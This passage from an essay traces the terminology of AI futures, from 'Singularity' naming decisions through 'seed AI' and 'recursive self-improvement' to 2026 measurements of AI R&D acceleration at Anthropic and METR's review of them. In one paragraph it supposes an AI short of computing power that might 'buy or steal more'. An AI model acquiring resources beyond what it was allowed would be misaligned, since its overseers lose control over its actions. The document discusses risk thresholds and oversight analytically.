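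We can only guess why Smart renamed the website. In February 2005 the Acceleration Studies Foundation's newsletter, *Accelerating Times* (2005), explained two other name changes but did not mention the website. Smart's organization, previously the Institute for the Study of Accelerating Change, had become a foundation and wanted a "briefer title", and the newsletter had previously been called *Tech Tidbits*. Neither old name contained "Singularity". The simplest explanation is that Smart wanted the names of his projects to match.

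Smart's lectures suggest another reason for dropping the word. Chou's *John Smart* describes a talk Smart gave to about thirty people at Stanford in 2003, in which he listed six types of singularity, from the mathematical kind to black holes. The technological kind combined at least seven ideas, including discontinuity, unknowability and change that becomes instantaneous. If "singularity" could mean so many things, Smart would need to explain what a website called SingularityWatch covered.

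Smart also had a chart that divided history since 1390 into technological cycles, each ten years shorter than the one before. The first lasted 110 years, and the eleventh would last ten and end in 2050. A twelfth cycle would have no length, so the pattern cannot continue. Smart filled the decade after 2050 with several very short revolutions and put the technological singularity at the end of it, in about 2060.

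This scheme treats acceleration as evidence for the singularity. Someone could accept that the cycles have been getting shorter and still doubt that anything special will happen in 2060. Smart seems to have been aware of the difference. In a conference announcement, the Institute for Accelerating Change (2003) quoted him as saying that it existed "because accelerating change is a fact", whereas his 2005 biography called the technological singularity a "hypothesis". "Acceleration" may have been the better name for a project meant to start from a claim its visitors would accept.

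Smart probably did not drop the word out of embarrassment. His foundation's newsletter kept discussing the technological singularity under that heading, and he was an adviser to Singularity University seven years later, when Danaylov (2012) interviewed him in *John Smart*. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's own history lists the university among its "fellow organizations". The foundation did not keep "acceleration" everywhere either. In 2024 it renamed its research community the Evo-Devo Institute, after evolution and development, because its interests had grown wider than accelerating change.

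Singularity University was comfortable with the word the institute gave up. Its 2012 press release listed AI and robotics as one field of study alongside energy, biotechnology, medicine, nanotechnology and several more. Many people now took "Singularity" to mean fast progress in every technology, which suited a school with such a wide range of subjects. Muehlhauser seemed to accept this wider use in the same press release, saying the word's meaning had "broadened" since 2000.

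Despite its name, Singularity University had Google, Cisco, General Electric and Nokia among its corporate partners by 2012, and had taught students and business leaders from more than 70 countries at a NASA research park. It still used the name in March 2019, when it announced that it had bought the media company Futurism (Singularity University, 2019). By then its mission was to help leaders apply "exponential technologies".

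Executives and mathematicians may react differently to the word "Singularity". An executive who attends a course at Singularity University can treat the name as a bit of showmanship, but a mathematician who takes a research job at a Singularity Institute has to explain it for years to colleagues who already know the word as a mathematical term.

### Whether a new name changes how people react

Nearly everyone who argued over these names assumed that a better one would change how people responded. Most of them were reporting or imagining other people's reactions, though Tim Tyler was describing his own when he advised enthusiasts to drop "Singularity" for the sake of their credibility.

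MIRI's market research is better evidence than that, because the institute asked some of the people it wanted to reach. But the announcement omits how many people took part, which names they compared and how strongly they felt. The researchers also said that they *could* feel awkward, a prediction about their own behavior. People often turn down jobs because of salary or location, and it is hard to know how many would have turned one down because of the institute's name.

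The institute's later history doesn't show how much the new name helped, because other things changed at about the same time. By July 2022 the institute had received more than $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, and the more respectable name may deserve some of the credit. But around the time of the renaming, the institute also handed over its conference and its rationality training, and began to spend much more of its money on research. One LessWrong reader wrote about the renaming, "Still the same people, doing the same things", but the institute's work had changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the year after the renaming and brought the whole subject a new audience.

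Comparing the organizations with one another also doesn't show whether "Singularity" is the more persuasive word. Smart's newsletter, with "Accelerating" in its title, had about 3,100 readers in 2005, while Singularity University was soon working with some of the largest companies in the world. But the university also had Kurzweil, corporate money and a campus in Silicon Valley.

Changing only the term for a technology can change what people think of it. In 2022, the psychologist Markus Langer and his colleagues tested this for systems that make decisions about people, in two studies with 397 and 622 participants. They gave participants the same descriptions but varied whether the system was called, for example, an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the system was and, in some cases, how much they trusted it.

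But these were all names for a machine, and the participants were members of the public judging a system they had never heard of. Langer and his colleagues did not test "Singularity", "intelligence explosion" or any other name for the process. The institute's difficulty was also different, because the AI researcher in its story already had a firm opinion about the Singularity and was applying it to the wrong people. A new name can prevent that mistake, but it can do little to persuade a reader who understands what the institute expects and thinks it absurd.

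The institute could have tested this with a fairly small trial before it gave up its name. If 30% of AI researchers would read its summary to the end under the old name and 45% under a neutral one, it would have needed to send the summary to about 160 researchers under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% against 35%, would have taken nearly 1,400 researchers under each name.

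## Recursive self-improvement and R&D acceleration: names for the mechanism

Yudkowsky wanted to build the transhuman AI that others were debating, so he needed terms for how it would work. In *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), posted to the Extropians list on 7 September, he announced a half-finished document on designing one. Its other titles included "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and "The Art of Seed AIs". He said Max More had prompted it by doubting that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence.

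Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* described a seed AI as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself to become more intelligent. It would then go on "re-redesigning with that increased intelligence" until it surpassed people. "Seed AI" referred to a machine that a team could set out to write, while Good's "intelligence explosion" referred to what would happen after somebody built one. Yudkowsky hoped to finish a seed AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in playing games and designing circuits. Eurisko never surpassed people, so a seed AI in this sense could fail to grow.

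### What "recursive" adds

The idea of machines that improve with practice already existed. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* mentions Arthur Samuel, who wrote about machine learning in 1959. But a program that learns a game usually gets better at the game without getting better at learning. "Recursive" adds that the improved system makes the next improvement. Programmers similarly call a procedure recursive if it uses itself as one of its steps.

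If engineers of constant ability add 10 points to a system in every round, a system that starts at 100 reaches 200 after ten rounds and 600 after fifty. If the system does the work instead, and each round adds 10% of its current level, it reaches 259 after ten rounds and about 11,700 after fifty.

More had also pointed out that people have not made themselves much smarter. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky replied that the brain does not enhance itself in the relevant sense. Genes produce a process that wires up the brain, but the brain does not redesign that process, so the series "isn't even circular". In another message that month, Yudkowsky contrasted AI with technology for enhancing human intelligence, where people improve the technology and the technology improves people. That cycle has two stages and takes years, whereas he thought an AI could improve itself in a single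 stage.

Yudkowsky's example of how this might work involved no new hardware. The first seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to run a crude mind. If it then rewrote its code to be as efficient as the brain, it could maintain its old level of intelligence on 1% of the hardware and use the rest to become more intelligent. He called the stage at which such gains start to sustain one another the "Transcend Point", and Hanson quoted this the next day as the basic hypothesis of seed AI. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI with less spare hardware might get stuck at about the human level, though for ten years at most.

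The wording took a few years to settle. Yudkowsky wrote of "self-enhancing" intelligences in 1998. In May 2000 he presented *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a new version of an earlier document, as a guide to building "a self-improving or 'seed' AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) listed "self-improvement" and "recursive self-enhancement" as separate reasons why AIs might quickly pass the human level, and by 2002 he was writing "recursive self-improvement". He later declared everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", but by then other people were using the phrase.

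"Seed AI" did less well. LessWrong's wiki entry once defined it as the starting point for a recursively self-improving AI, and later as an AI that rewrites its own source code without human help. According to the page history, an editor has since marked the entry as out of date because it still described the Singularity Institute as trying to build one. The metaphor was also a little too comforting, because a seed AI, unlike a real seed, could change the plan it was growing from.

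### Reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much each round of improvement contributes to the next, which the word "recursive" does not indicate. Just as a company can spend its profits on machines that earn more profits, an AI can use its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking.

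Yudkowsky began with the analogy of a nuclear pile, as Turing had, but thought microeconomics was a better model because it studies people and firms that look for the best return and work around obstacles. If an engineer pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a heap of uranium bricks, the bricks do not try to push it out, but an AI that ran short of computing power might buy or steal more. Unlike "chain reaction", the name "microeconomics" therefore implies that the thing growing has goals.

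He gave names to three possible outcomes, using k for the return as physicists do for neutrons:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. Perhaps an AI that does an amount of work w on itself gains only log(w). A million units of work then yield a gain of 13.8, and adding that gain to the work raises the next result by about 0.00001.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly more than 1, as it has been for the world economy. AIs speed up growth, but no single one contributes more than a tiny part of it.
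- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Combustion can still be fast. At the fast end of Hanson's forecast, which Yudkowsky cited, the world economy would double every month and be 4,096 times as large after a year.

He explained in a footnote that he wrote "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. His account of reinvestment would thus also fit a company whose staff and AI systems work together to improve those systems, which is what many people now mean by recursive self-improvement.

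### From a program to a company

In academic writing, "recursive self-improvement" long referred to software. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed types of self-improving programs and their computational limits. Current AI models don't fit this picture very well. A model consists mainly of billions of numbers that developers set by training, and it has no readable program for its thinking that it could open and edit. It can still help improve AI by writing the code and running the experiments for the next model.

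Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". "Self" has become looser here, since building a successor does not improve the original system. Claude Opus 4, for example, did not get any better when Anthropic released the models that replaced it. But the definition requires full autonomy, and Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet". Fortune (2026) repeated the definition.

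Huang, discussing Anthropic's essay, kept the idea of AI building its successor but dropped the requirement that it do so autonomously. He described recursive self-improvement as an engineering claim about a feedback loop, which "may be weak, partial, and heavily supervised". By that definition, Anthropic already has recursive self-improvement, since it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

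A writer on LessWrong used "recursive self-improvement" even more broadly, to mean any improvement that compounds. Language and technology have compounded for thousands of years, so on this view recursive self-improvement began long ago, and the only interesting question is who or what controls it. Tim Tyler had said much the same about the intelligence explosion.

This writer wanted people who fear that AI will kill everyone to drop almost all of this vocabulary. The writer thought "recursive self-improvement" sounded like a self-help book and "singularity" only added confusion. "Intelligence explosion" and "foom" described something reasonable, but outsiders found the terms silly and didn't engage with the ideas behind them. The writer recommended "sudden capabilities increase" instead, and advised using "recursive" only when necessary. The writer accepted "loss of control" for ordinary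 failures, such as an AI that steers a car into a ditch, but preferred "value lock-in" for the outcome that worried these people most, in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future.

"Sudden capabilities increase" is less silly, but it leaves out the mechanism, since a company might also cause one by buying ten times as many chips. "Value lock-in" describes what the writer wanted to prevent, but a permanent human dictatorship could also cause it. The writer doubted that people would give up the other terms, and cared most about getting them to adopt this one.

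Journalists have not treated "recursive self-improvement" as an especially dull term. TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* credited Anthropic's essay with introducing the idea, which was decades old, and told readers that "it's as bad as it sounds". Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Another skeptic, Giansiracusa, apparently connected the term with an older one, telling the magazine that the companies were "flirting with the idea of the singularity".

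### Double the rate of what?

Researchers who want to measure the process have mostly chosen other terms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed metrics for how much of AI research and development machines do and for the effects of this automation, such as whether people can still oversee the work. Benchmarks alone may not answer these questions, because a model can do well on a test without taking over much real work. Automation can also happen without acceleration. If machines took over half of a laboratory's tasks and worked at exactly the speed of the people they replaced, and those people left, the laboratory's research would go no faster.

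Anthropic's figures depend on the measure. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

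Even a true eightfold gain in coding would make an engineer only about 1.8 times as productive if coding took half of the working day and everything else went no faster. Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company for its exact survey question and for estimates with a more precise meaning, such as "serial labor acceleration". "Serial" refers to people working faster rather than more people working in parallel. Adding people may not help when each experiment depends on the last. A comment on Redwood Research's blog added that "fraction of work done by AIs" is not very useful, because AI changes which work a company does. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cited these fixes as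 work that would not have happened otherwise, so they did not save anyone four years.

Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks contained the same ambiguity. The February 2026 version had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said readers could take this to mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and it clarified the wording in April.

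Under the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is reached if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the rate of the fastest extended period without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This last condition brings back the feedback in Good's idea, without which a laboratory could double its pace once and then accelerate no further.

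Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81×. If researchers fit two years of algorithmic progress into the year but computing power still only tripled, the gain would be 9 × 3 = 27×, or one and a half years of progress.

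### METR's assessment

The nonprofit evaluator METR used "acceleration" in the title of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is accelerating AI research and development at the company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

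This conclusion is narrower than the title because it covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

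The "AI" in "AI R&D acceleration" can refer to what the researchers are developing or to what is speeding them up. METR treated these as separate questions and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one year, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year of progress.

METR (2026) had already found a use for the term that spring, when it objected in a review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. People who have a name only for the end of the process, such as "recursive self-improvement" in Anthropic's strict sense, can easily overlook the acceleration that comes before it.

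A numerical threshold also lets outsiders challenge a convenient description more exactly than they could with a term like "Singularity". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

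But most people cannot check the figures themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. And because the threshold depends partly on what the company expects, two people with the same data could still disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

Calm wording such as "double" also makes it easy to miss the size of the change. In Anthropic's example, three years at the normal rate give a combined gain of 729×, while three years at double that rate give about 531,000×. AP (2026) described METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader might take this to mean only that new products will come out more often.

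Some writers therefore translate the terms back. Anthropic had promised in the spring to publish more about how AI was speeding up its work, under the heading "AI-driven R&D". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which had "Intelligence explosion" in its headline, described this as a promise to tell readers "when the machine starts building itself". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly treated METR's assessment as a measure of how close the world was to recursive self-improvement, which he thought would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

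These translations show why people measure the acceleration, but they also add forecasts to the measurement. Someone could accept all of METR's figures and still expect progress to slow down again when the easy improvements run out.

The choice of term would matter most in a law. Lorica thinks METR's finding makes it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Under Anthropic's strict definition, a rule about recursive self-improvement would apply only once a system could build its successor without people, but under Huang's it would already cover any laboratory whose models help write the next model's code.
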